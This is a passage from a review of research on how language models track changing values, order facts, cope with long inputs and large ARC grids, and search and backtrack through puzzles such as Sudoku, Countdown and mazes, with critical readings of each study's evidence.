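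Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 5 updates to 10 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Most wrong answers were values that a later update had replaced. More updates also make the text longer, but accuracy still fell when Wang and Sun kept the length constant, so the old values themselves lower accuracy. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, while a larger context window made no significant difference. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values barely helped.

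A chain of thought creates the same situation when it updates a total or the contents of a grid. But the models that Wang and Sun tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their task is harder than most puzzles because it requires 46 values at once. Claude Sonnet 5's success with 320 changes to one total suggests that a newer model can track a single value well.

Psychologists distinguish between storing information and manipulating it, and language models are much better at storing it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) used standard tests of human working memory on six open models from 2024. All six repeated 50 digits in order almost without error, whereas people manage about seven. When the models had to repeat only 15 digits in reverse, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 83% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 18% of the time, and Qwen2-7B never did.

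The comparison with people is unfair, because a person hears each digit once while the model can attend to the whole list throughout. The gap between forward and reverse copying is more informative. The digits are equally available in both tasks, so the models must be failing to pick out the right one next. When copying forwards, the model always needs the digit after the one it last copied, whereas in reverse it needs the digit before it.

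### Facts in the order of their use

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, argue that this preference for the order of the text affects reasoning in general. They began with Befunge, an obscure programming language in which arrows control the direction of execution. A program on a single line can run left to right, right to left, or back and forth. They asked GPT-4o to predict the output of 200 short programs of each kind, each printing at most five characters. Its accuracy was highest on programs that ran only left to right, and fell sharply when execution started from the right-hand end or changed direction repeatedly.

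The researchers then reordered the facts in mathematics problems. They chose problems that stated at least three essential facts in a different order from the one the published solution used. GPT-4o listed the facts in the solution's order, then rewrote the problem from the original text and this list, without seeing the solution again. One version presented the facts in the solution's order and another in reverse. The models tried each version up to 15 times.

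GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all did better when the facts came in the order they were used. Reversing the facts hurt less than this ordering helped, and in some cases the models did slightly better on the reversed problems than on the originals. For DeepSeek-R1, putting the facts in order of use raised the chance that at least one attempt succeeded but made little difference to whether most attempts did. Reasoning models may be able to compensate by arranging the facts themselves, though results from one model are weak evidence for that.

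The reversed version is a useful control because GPT-4o rewrote both versions from the same list of facts, so better wording alone can't explain the difference between them. But the order of the facts can also hint at what to do first. The plain chains of Rameshkumar and colleagues left less room for such hints because they had no branches to choose between, and models still became almost perfect when the links came in path order.

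Zhou and colleagues suspect that models learn from human text to discuss things in the order they appear. To test this, they wrote unsolvable problems full of invented words and measured how far each model's answer departed from the order of the words in the problem. Across twelve models, those that departed further tended to rank higher in coding and mathematics, with a correlation of about 0.87.

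This measure is less convincing than the reordering experiment because repetition raises the score. A model that wrote every invented word four times, in the original order, would score 0.75, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 0.758. Reasoning models write long answers that return to the same terms, so they would score well even if they never changed the order.

The effect was also hard to remove. Training on 1,000 problems with misaligned facts raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on competition mathematics from 38.9% to 44.4%, but lowered Mixtral-8x7B's from 29.6% to 20.4%. Asking models to order the facts before solving the problem didn't consistently help either.

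### A longer input with the same problem

A longer list normally means more text and more work. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by adding filler to short problems. They put the facts first, then up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays, then the question. The tasks included school mathematics, programming, multiple-choice questions and a simple sum, in which the model read the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them.

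They first checked whether the models could still find the facts. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 out of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word. Yet its accuracy on those problems was 24% lower than without the essays. A series of controls then removed other explanations:

- Replacing the essays with blank spaces left nothing distracting to read, but accuracy still fell on every task for Llama and for Mistral-7B, the other small model.
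- Moving the blank spaces in front of the facts put the facts right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.
- Masking the filler made it invisible to attention, so that only the positions of the remaining tokens changed. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on the simple sum fell from 97% to 47%.

The recitation test shows only that a model can find the facts when asked for them, not that it found them while solving the problem. The masking test is stronger, since the model had nothing else to attend to. Du and colleagues suggest that models learn to reason mainly at the positions most common in their training data and do worse at unfamiliar ones.

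Larger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o still got every simple sum right. Its score on school mathematics fell by seven percentage points, while Gemini 2.0's rose by six. The results for Claude are doubtful because its figures for two different tasks are identical in every column. Its reported score on the multiple-choice questions also fell to about 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests refusals or badly formatted answers.

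Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant facts, then solves the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only those facts and the question. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. For GPT-4o, on a different test with long documents, it added at most about four percentage points.

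There is little evidence on newer models. Dai and Fan put 5,000 to 20,000 tokens of neutral text in front of their counting task, and none of the replies they checked changed. They tried this on only one service, a coding assistant running a Claude Opus model.

A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes hardly more text to state than a three-disk one, so the length of the question can't explain the failures on this puzzle. However, the reasoning a model has already written becomes input for every later step. Du and colleagues suggest this may be why very long chains of thought sometimes hurt performance, but their experiments don't test it because they lengthened only the prompt.

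### Large grids in ARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits. In December 2024, days after OpenAI announced its model o3, anokas sorted the results of several models by grid size in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*.

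Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled when the example grids had more than 512 cells in total. For o3, the limit was perhaps 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model whose limit rises above that size will score much higher even if it is no better at finding rules. People's success rates didn't depend on grid size, which suggests that the larger puzzles don't have harder rules.

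The layout of the text may explain this. In a grid 30 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically can be about 60 tokens apart, so an object that a person sees at a glance reaches the model as scattered digits. In earlier work with models such as GPT-4, anokas and colleagues found that letting a model try both row-by-row and column-by-column versions of a grid could improve its score by as much as a factor of two.

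To change the size of a puzzle without changing its rule, anokas duplicated every row and column, which makes each grid four times as large. Of 57 puzzles that o1-mini had solved in an earlier test, it solved 39 again at the first attempt at their original size. It solved only 8 of those 39 in the enlarged form. Luck can't account for a drop that large, because o1-mini repeated its success about two-thirds of the time when the size stayed the same.

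The enlarged puzzles also require an answer four times as long, however, so the model may have understood the grid and then made a mistake writing out the answer. In several of its failures, o3 apparently had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. The experiment therefore shows that o1-mini can fail because of size alone, but not whether it fails at reading the grid or at writing the answer. Both models are now old, and anokas could not run the enlarged puzzles on o3.

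*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated perception from reasoning in similar puzzles, with the grids given to models as images. One model first described each image in words, without seeing the others, and a model then used the descriptions to help solve the puzzle. This worked significantly better than solving it from the images alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions, a weaker model solving with them came close to the strong model's own score.

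They also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. That share is probably an upper estimate, because they assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, and perception comes before reasoning. The figure also doesn't apply to grids written as digits, where the model receives every cell exactly and has to work out which ones belong together.

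## Trying options and undoing them in written text

To count or add up a list, a model has to visit each entry once and keep its place. A puzzle with choices also requires backtracking, because some choices will fail.

### Depth first, breadth first, and what it takes to go back

Depth-first search follows one choice as far as it will go, then returns to the most recent decision that still has an untried option. The earlier search for numbers from the list 9, 7, 5, 3 that add up to 15 was depth-first. Breadth-first search extends every partial solution by one step before extending any of them further. On the same list, it would test the four single numbers, then the six pairs, and then add a third number to the pairs whose total is still below 15.

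Breadth-first search never has to undo anything, and the first solution it reaches has the fewest steps, so programmers use it to find shortest paths. But it needs a lot of memory. With four numbers it has to keep only five pairs, but with twenty there are 184,756 ways to choose ten, and it has to keep every one whose total isn't yet too high. Depth-first search through twenty numbers never has more than twenty open decisions, but it must be able to undo them.

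A program can undo a choice by recording each change and reversing it, or by saving a copy of the whole state before each decision. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tests the second method on a neural network that solves Sudoku. The software stores the last 64 decisions, along with the grid before each one. When it restores a grid, it must also rule out the choice that failed, or the network may repeat it. In the version trained for longer, going back to a saved grid was no more accurate than restarting the puzzle.

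A chain of thought has to keep such records as text. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives a sample of training text for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In the sample, the numbers are 96, 11, 78 and 22, and the target is 16. The first step is 96 − 78 = 18, which leaves 11, 22 and 18. The next two attempts, 22 − 11 and 18 − 11, fail, and after each one the text lists 11, 22 and 18 again. Then 22 / 11 = 2 leads to the answer, 18 − 2 = 16. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses a similar format for 4 × 4 Sudoku, where every step contains the complete grid and a tag marks each backtrack.

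If a model restates the full state after every step, the current state is always nearby in the text, but the text gets long. A 9 × 9 Sudoku with 45 empty cells would take 45 grids, or 3,645 written cells, even without a wrong guess. Writing only the changes saves most of those tokens, but the model then has to work out the current grid from all the changes that haven't been undone.

A written search can therefore fail in three quite different ways.

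| Fault | What it would look like in the four-number example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too much search | Every line is correct, but the tokens run out before the answer | A better method, or more tokens |
| Unsystematic search | The trace never tries 7 as a starting number, or tries 9 and 5 twice | A record of the options already tried |
| Faulty restoration | After undoing the 5, the trace continues from 14 instead of 9 | A saved copy of the earlier state |

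One fault can also lead to another. A model that restores the wrong total may skip the branch that contains the answer, and one that keeps repeating itself will run out of tokens even on a puzzle that needs little search.

### The price of trying everything

Suppose a model needs 20 tokens to write down one subset of a list and check its total. The table shows how many tokens it needs to go through every subset.

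| Numbers in the list | Subsets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 81,920 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 655,360 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |

The longest reply that Anthropic's current models can write is 128,000 tokens, which is enough to check every subset of a list of twelve numbers but not thirteen. Each added number doubles the number of subsets, so doubling the limit would make room for only one more number. A conventional program can check the roughly one million subsets of a twenty-number list in about a second.

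A better method helps far more than a higher limit. The model could split the twenty numbers into two groups of ten, list the 1,024 possible totals of each group, and look for two totals, one from each list, that add up to the target. Writing the lists would take about 41,000 tokens instead of 21 million. But the model would then have to find a matching pair among more than two thousand entries, so retrieving the right entries would replace much of the difficulty of searching through combinations.

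### Difficulty measured in executed lines

*LongReasonArena* measures how much work a problem takes by running a program that solves it. The researchers took exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and had GPT-5 write code that generates inputs of different sizes. They ran a correct solution on each input and counted the lines of code it executed, so three lines inside a loop that runs ten times count as 30. Language models then had to work out the answer step by step instead of replying with code. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, for five of the fourteen models.

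| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed lines | 100 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Median executed lines | 1,197 | 30,683 | 183,628 |
| Median input length (tokens) | 66 | 680 | 2,702 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 48.3 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.1 | 29.1 | 17.6 |
| o3 | 65.4 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| QwQ | 56.2 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 25.0 | 7.3 | 4.3 |

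Seven computer science students got 75% of 20 Level 1 questions right. They could use tools but could not run a program for the whole problem.

Accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of executed lines. Based on the medians, GPT-5 lost about 26 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines. This decline is much slower than a constant error rate per line would produce. Under the pⁿ formula, a model that scores 84.2% at 1,197 lines should score about 1% at 30,683 lines, but GPT-5 scored 48.3%. The comparison is rough because a mixture of easy and hard exercises also flattens the curve.

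The models also can't have been executing all those lines. The researchers estimate that a line takes at least ten tokens to work through, so a Level 3 problem should take at least a million tokens. QwQ could write at most about 32,000 tokens per answer and still solved 13.4% of Level 3 problems, so it must have found shorter routes or guessed well. The count of executed lines therefore measures the work of one particular program, and a model may need to do far less.

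The test excludes every exercise for which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved all five Level 3 samples, so GPT-5's score of 27.8% is lower than it would be on an unfiltered set. Inputs also get longer from level to level, and accuracy dropped sharply once they passed about 100 tokens. Some of the decline that seems to come from search may therefore be due to input length.

The researchers extended the context window of only one model, Qwen3-8B. Its scores changed by 0.3 percentage points or less when the window grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, so running out of room to write was evidently not its main problem.

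### Finding an earlier number again

The researchers looked more closely at QwQ on Two Sum and Word Search, the list and word tasks described earlier. In Two Sum, QwQ had to give the positions of the two numbers that add up to a target. The usual method goes through the list once, subtracts each number from the target, and checks whether the result has already appeared. QwQ's accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the list's length and reached zero at 1,000 numbers. The two-group method for adding up subsets uses lists of about that size, so QwQ probably could not have used that shortcut.

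In QwQ's traces, 98% of the equations were correct, so arithmetic wasn't the cause. In shorter lists, QwQ usually found the right two numbers but gave the wrong positions. In one trace, it skipped the value of entry 75 and put entry 76's value there, so every later position was off by one. In longer lists, it more often failed to find the pair. In one case, it correctly worked out that −29,780 had to be paired with 31,753 to reach the target, then stated that 31,753 wasn't in the list, although that number had come up earlier as entry 156.

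Errors can accumulate in Two Sum, although *LongReasonArena* argues that they can't because the calculation for each entry is independent of the others. The subtractions are independent, but skipping one entry makes all the later positions wrong. Two Sum also shows that a model can fail at a basic part of search, checking whether something has come up before, even when the task involves no backtracking.

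### Missed branches and repeated ones

Word Search required backtracking because QwQ had to trace the word through neighbouring letters on the board without using any cell twice. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the word's length, and by 20 letters QwQ struggled to solve any puzzles.

In one trace, the model repeatedly followed the same eight cells to the same dead end and never tried the branch that led to the answer. Its traces contained an average of only 4.9 distinct routes that matched at least the first three letters of the word. The researchers conclude that the model explored too little. The low count alone doesn't establish this, because most boards may contain few such routes, but repeating the same dead end is clearly unsystematic.

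Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, offer a mathematical model of such behaviour. The search goes through a tree with two branches at every decision, d decisions deep, in which m of the endpoints are solutions. At each decision, the searcher has some probability of forgetting one of the branches and everything beyond it. If q is the probability of not forgetting, the chance of finding at least one solution is

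P(success) = 1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ.

The term qᵈ⁻¹ is the chance that no omission cuts off a given solution. Subtracting it from one gives the chance of missing that solution, and raising the result to the power m gives the chance of missing all m solutions. The table uses q = 95%.

| Decisions (d) | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 40 | 14% | 77% |
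| 80 | 2% | 16% |

With ten solutions, a careless searcher looks almost perfect up to 20 decisions and then fails badly. If there is only one solution, the formula has the same shape as pⁿ, so we can't tell from an accuracy curve alone whether the searcher is forgetting branches or accumulating ordinary errors.

The formula makes three simplifying assumptions. It treats every forgotten branch as the one that mattered, although forgetting a useless branch does no harm. It treats the ten solutions as independent, although two solutions on the same branch would be lost together. Most importantly, it allows more than d × 2ᵈ moves, which is about 21 million at 20 decisions. In the lower rows of the table, a language model that tried every branch would run out of tokens long before forgetting could determine whether it found a solution.

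Lu and colleagues call a search systematic if it makes only permitted moves, reaches a solution, and takes only the steps needed to find solutions or rule out dead ends. This definition doesn't separate disorderly searching from running out of tokens, since an orderly search that ran out before reaching a solution would also fail it.

Researchers tested six models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on listing every distinct order of a set of items, some of them identical. As the full list grew, the models found a smaller share of the orders, and this decline came sooner for small models than for large ones. The length of the answer may account for part of the decline. Listing all 5,040 orders of seven different items would take about 50,000 tokens at ten tokens per order, but the three smaller models had a limit of 32,768.

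The individual traces are more convincing evidence of poor record-keeping. When asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 at least three times, each time as if for the first time. It eventually found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2), so an unsystematic search can still succeed. Repetition prevents success only when it uses up the tokens or never ends, as in the loops that some models fall into.

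### Mazes solved in prose

A maze is a good test of record-keeping because it has few cells but a great many routes. A solver who crosses off each cell after visiting it needs to visit each one only once, while a solver who keeps no record can reach the same cell repeatedly by different routes.

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested models from the spring of 2026 on MazeBench, which contains 110 pictures of mazes. The models had to give the shortest route or report that there was none. Claude models, whose reasoning was visible, first transcribed the picture as rows of open cells and walls. They then wrote out a route, tried another when the first ran into a wall, and compared lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still wrote out a grid when prompted not to write one or search step by step.

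The "BFS" in the title stands for breadth-first search, but the published excerpt looks more like depth-first search, since the model follows one route at a time. It then picks the shortest of the few routes it has tried, whereas a true breadth-first search would guarantee the shortest possible route.

On the 100 smaller mazes, GPT-5.5 solved 15 without reasoning and 96 at medium reasoning effort. The Claude models did far worse. To test whether they had trouble reading the picture or searching the maze, Rodríguez Salgado gave two of them the correct grid as text. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 31 solved mazes to 90. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 with the text grids at low reasoning effort, compared with 6 from the pictures without reasoning and 2 from the pictures at low effort, so the added reasoning can't explain its gain. Both models could search small mazes fairly well once they had the right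 grid.

GPT-5.5 solved only 4 of the 10 largest mazes, which measured 20 × 20. Three of those four had no route, so it found a correct route in just one of the seven mazes that had one. Only two of the six failures hit the limit of 8,192 tokens, although Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to routes too long to find within that limit. In three of the other failures GPT-5.5 gave a wrong route of the right length, and in the last it wrongly reported that there was no route.

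The token limit should also have left enough room for an orderly search. Walls filled between 35% and 55% of the large mazes, leaving at most about 260 open cells. At 20 tokens per cell, visiting them all would take about 5,200 tokens, plus those needed to write out the grid. GPT-5.5 may have searched the mazes inefficiently or misread the pictures. The experiment with text grids covered only the smaller mazes, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

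### Returning to the wrong place

To test whether models can restore an earlier state, researchers have to remove the other sources of difficulty. *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this. It tested models on 500 positions from each of four kinds of puzzle and told them whether each position could still lead to a solution. If it could, the model had to make one legal move to a new position that could also lead to a solution. If it couldn't, the model had to go back exactly one step. The prompt also listed the positions already visited, so going back required neither search nor judgement.

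| Correct moves (%) | Sudoku | Graph colouring | Game of 24 | Logic grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70.2 | 65.0 | 86.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48.8 | 46.4 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 49.4 | 23.0 | 10.0 |

In Sudoku, most models did much better at moving forward than at going back. Every model's most common error was failing to return to the previous position. Some jumped back two or more steps, and some produced a wrong position. Recognising a dead end was also a separate skill from leaving it. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o judged positions correctly on its own 82.6% of the time, but it made only 23.0% of the moves correctly even with the verdict available.

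This is the most direct evidence that restoring an earlier state is itself difficult, but the scoring was strict. The reasoning models' second most common error was to go back one step and immediately try the next option, which a sensible solver would also do. Jumping back two steps is more serious because it can skip untried options. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are out of date.

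*BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a failed return in a long trace. Two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model, were given a Sudoku with 45 empty cells. The ordinary version filled 12 cells correctly, then placed a second 2 in a row and continued without correcting the error. The reasoning version filled 28 cells before it reached one that, according to its trace, could be either 1 or 5.

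The model worked through both options, 1 and 5, in writing, then chose 1 and filled seven more cells. It then found two 1s in the same row and tried to go back. By then the trace contained established numbers, numbers that followed from choosing 1, and numbers that followed from choosing 5, and the model could no longer tell them apart. It wrote "I'm confused about the current state", looked for the last position known to be correct, failed to find it, and finished with three rule violations.

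The failure began when the model misread the puzzle. The row already had a 1 among the printed clues, so 1 was never a legal choice. This mistake forced the model into a backtrack that it couldn't carry out. Srivastava and colleagues present the failure as a collapse of state during backtracking, which fairly describes how the trace ended.

The same model also lost track of the state in a puzzle that required no search. In a Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, it made the first 89 of the 127 moves correctly, then stopped to look for a shorter solution. It explored three alternatives over 2,400 tokens, and when it returned to the original solution, it had the disks in the wrong places. It had apparently confused moves it had only considered with moves it had made.

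By contrast, Srivastava and colleagues describe GPT-5 and o3 each solving a logic problem with 12 true-or-false variables through an orderly search that took 18 decisions. The researchers suggest that 12 values are few enough to keep track of. That may be right, but both models are also much stronger than Qwen3-4B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of values.

They also report that in 500 failed runs, 87.6% of the reasoning models' attempted corrections introduced new errors. This sample leaves out successful runs, where corrections are more likely to have worked, so the rate across all runs is probably much lower.

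### Comparing failed traces with successful ones

The same problem affects the best-known figures from *LongReasonArena*, which used GPT-5 to label the errors in QwQ's wrong answers. GPT-5 labeled 71.1% of these answers as having retrieval failures, meaning that QwQ had forgotten an earlier result or misread the input. It labeled 89.2% as having backtracking failures, so at least 60% had both.

The researchers didn't apply these two labels to correct traces. If 85% of QwQ's successful traces also contained a backtracking failure, the 89.2% rate in its failed traces would explain almost nothing. The backtracking label is also very broad. It covers getting stuck on one stretch of reasoning, but also failing to explore alternatives adequately, which is almost by definition true of any search that misses a solution. The figures show that these faults are common in QwQ's failures, but not that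 they caused them.

The researchers did compare successful and failed traces on a narrower fault they call harmful oscillation, in which the model moves from one wrong answer to another, returns to one it had already rejected, and makes no progress. On Level 1 problems, GPT-5 counted an average of 0.2 such episodes in successful traces and 1.03 in failed ones. This is much better evidence of a link, though it is uncertain which causes the other. A model that can't solve a problem keeps trying, which gives it more time to oscillate, and failed traces were in fact considerably longer.

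Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, compare failed and successful traces in more detail, using 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest puzzles and 5.7% of the hardest. Kimi K2 fell from 77.1% to 1.0%, while its average output grew from about 10,600 tokens to 61,300. Some scores seem to reflect faults in the test. For example, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 failed every Sudoku at the second level, yet GPT-5 solved all five at the third.

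The researchers turned traces from open models into graphs. Each point is a claim, such as "the cell at row 3, column 4 is 9", and each arrow leads from one claim to another that the model derived from it. Language models extracted the claims and the arrows, and a program checked the claims against the puzzle's rules and solution. The arrows are less reliable than the claims. The researchers checked 200 derivations by hand and found 151 entirely correct.

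This makes it possible to measure how much of a trace contributed to the answer. The detailed analysis used Tents, a puzzle about placing tents next to trees so that no two tents touch. In 85 solved puzzles, longer traces tended to contain more checking relative to the reasoning that produced the solution, with a correlation of 0.53. Most of the extra words were verification and side issues.

They then compared 10 failed traces with 35 correct ones from puzzles of the same sizes.

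| | Correct traces | Failed traces |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the graph | 168 | 256 |
| Share of claims that were correct | 90% | 78% |
| Share of claims that supported the solution | 43% | 33% |
| Position of the first error (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The failed traces wandered more and went wrong sooner. The puzzles were the same size, so larger grids can't explain the difference. An early mistake could have caused the wandering, since a model that has misplaced one tent will keep running into contradictions and have to look for a way out. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten failures, all from one kind of puzzle.

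The graphs also reveal almost nothing about whether a model has restored an earlier grid correctly. The program can check a claim about the final solution, but not one about the grid at a particular moment, such as "there is already a 4 in column 5", because Berdoz and colleagues found it too difficult to reconstruct the partial grids reliably from the text. If a model goes back to the wrong grid, the mistake can appear in the graph only when the model later fills in a wrong cell.

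## Experiments that make models backtrack more or less

Failed traces often contain more backtracking than successful ones, but this would be true even if backtracking did no harm. Harder problems have more dead ends, so models backtrack more on them, and models are also more likely to fail at them.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) shows how misleading such counts can be. The researchers counted backtracks in 100 attempts at each of 80 physics problems. The original model backtracked an average of 12.9 times in correct attempts and 31.4 times in incorrect ones. After reinforcement learning, the averages were 20.6 and 27.7, though the overall number of backtracks had hardly changed. The researchers conclude that training moved backtracking toward problems the model could solve. But a model that learns to solve harder problems will have more long attempts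 with many backtracks among its correct ones, even if it backtracks exactly as before.

Backtracking can also correlate with higher accuracy. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason without writing words between steps. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and then switched to another, and its accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest.

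To find out what backtracking does, researchers have to change how much a model backtracks while keeping the problems the same. They can do this during training, through the examples the model learns from, or afterwards, by interfering with its chain of thought.

### Training on complete searches

Language models learn mostly from finished solutions, which rarely contain mistakes. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on written-out searches for Countdown solutions, including every dead end.

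The Countdown sample in the previous section, with a target of 16, is a search of this kind. A conventional training example would contain only its three successful steps: 96 − 78 = 18, 22 / 11 = 2 and 18 − 2 = 16.

Gandhi and colleagues' model was 25% more accurate than models trained only on the best route to each solution. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), only 57% of the 500,000 searches it was trained on reached a solution. In a follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), researchers gave such a model the first steps of a correct solution, which left it less to search. The model could continue from there, although it had never seen such starting points in training.

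A model that writes out a search produces much more text than one that writes only a solution, so some of the 25% gain could come from the extra computation rather than from learning to backtrack.

### One long search or many short attempts

Tian Qin and colleagues dealt with this problem in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation. They trained small models from scratch on Countdown with four numbers and on hard Sudokus with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. For each game, one model learned from complete depth-first searches and another from only the correct path in each search. In the test, the first model wrote one long search, while the second made many short, independent attempts (parallel sampling) and was counted as solving a puzzle if any attempt was right.

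The researchers measured computation in arithmetic operations because longer texts take more computation per token. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so this part of the work grows with T(T + 1)/2 for a text of T tokens. By their formula, one 4,096-token search by the Countdown model takes about as much computation as eleven 512-token attempts, though it is only eight times as long as one attempt.

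With equal computation, parallel sampling did better at Countdown and written search did better at Sudoku. One reason is the quality of the searches that the models imitated. The program that wrote the Countdown searches sometimes discarded the right branch, and it solved only 57% of its puzzles. The model trained on those searches struggled with mostly the same puzzles, and enlarging the model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help. The Sudoku program solved nearly every puzzle, so a larger model could still learn more from it.

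The Countdown searches were also wordier than necessary. When the researchers left out the last step of each branch, the model had to work out that step without writing it. It then solved 124 of the 200 test puzzles, up from 102 and about as many as parallel sampling solved.

The games also differ in depth. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has about 60 cells to fill. To test whether this mattered, Qin and colleagues made Countdown deeper by joining two puzzles, so that the solver had to reach an intermediate target first. The advantage of parallel sampling shrank, and in some cases written search did better. They then made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. This reduced the advantage of written search in the larger of two models, but the result for the smaller model was unclear.

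Backtracking could have a greater advantage on deeper problems. Suppose that a try at either half of a double puzzle succeeds one time in ten. A model that starts afresh every time will get both halves right in about one attempt in a hundred. A model that keeps a correct first half and retries only the second needs about ten tries at each half, or twenty half-length tries in all. But this model has to recognise that the first half is right and return to the correct place after each failure.

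Parallel sampling had an advantage of its own in this comparison, because a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. That is reasonable for Countdown, where a program can check an answer instantly. Scoring only the most common answer gave about the same accuracy as a single attempt.

Reinforcement learning then changed how the two Countdown models compared. The model that had learned to backtrack now solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, more than the program it had imitated, and its searches became less like that program's. The other model got much better at solving a puzzle in one attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones helped less. Testing a model that has only imitated another program's searches may therefore understate how useful backtracking is. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a theoretical case for reinforcement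 learning over imitation when the examples to imitate are shortest paths, which contain no wrong turns.

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the loss of variety. They gave models chains of equations that split into two branches, only one of which led to the requested variable. Models trained on correct solutions learned to choose a branch with great confidence, whether or not it was the right one, so repeated attempts tended to repeat the same mistake. Models could avoid the wrong branch, and so didn't need to backtrack from it, when the training solutions worked backwards from the requested variable, which left no branch to choose, or began by explaining which branch the answer depended on.

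### How many backtracks to put in the examples

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of backtracks directly. They wrote training solutions that took a wrong branch a fixed number of times, each time returning to the last valid decision. They trained three models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, Sudoku and Arc 1D, a task in which the model works out the rule that changes one row of cells into another. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

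| Game and model | No backtracks | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc 1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc 1D, Llama3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
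| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Examples with zero backtracks worked best for Arc 1D, one for Countdown, and five or ten for Sudoku. In a later test with Qwen3.5-2B, a newer model, one backtrack was again best for Countdown. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems call for more backtracking in the examples.

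Going from no backtracks to one in the Countdown examples also increased the average output from 109 tokens to 796, so the gain may come partly from writing more. Going from one backtrack to three hardly changed the length, yet the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell by more than half. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion, that too many wrong turns in the examples can reduce accuracy even when the model writes about the same amount.

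The link with difficulty is less certain because it rests on three games that also differ in many other ways. Qwen2.5-3B's Sudoku scores also jump up and down, which looks more like unstable training than an effect of the number of backtracks. In a further test on mathematics problems, a very small model's score rose from 20.8% to 25.7% when a stronger model rewrote the solutions to add one backtrack. But the stronger model's explanations may also have been better in other ways.

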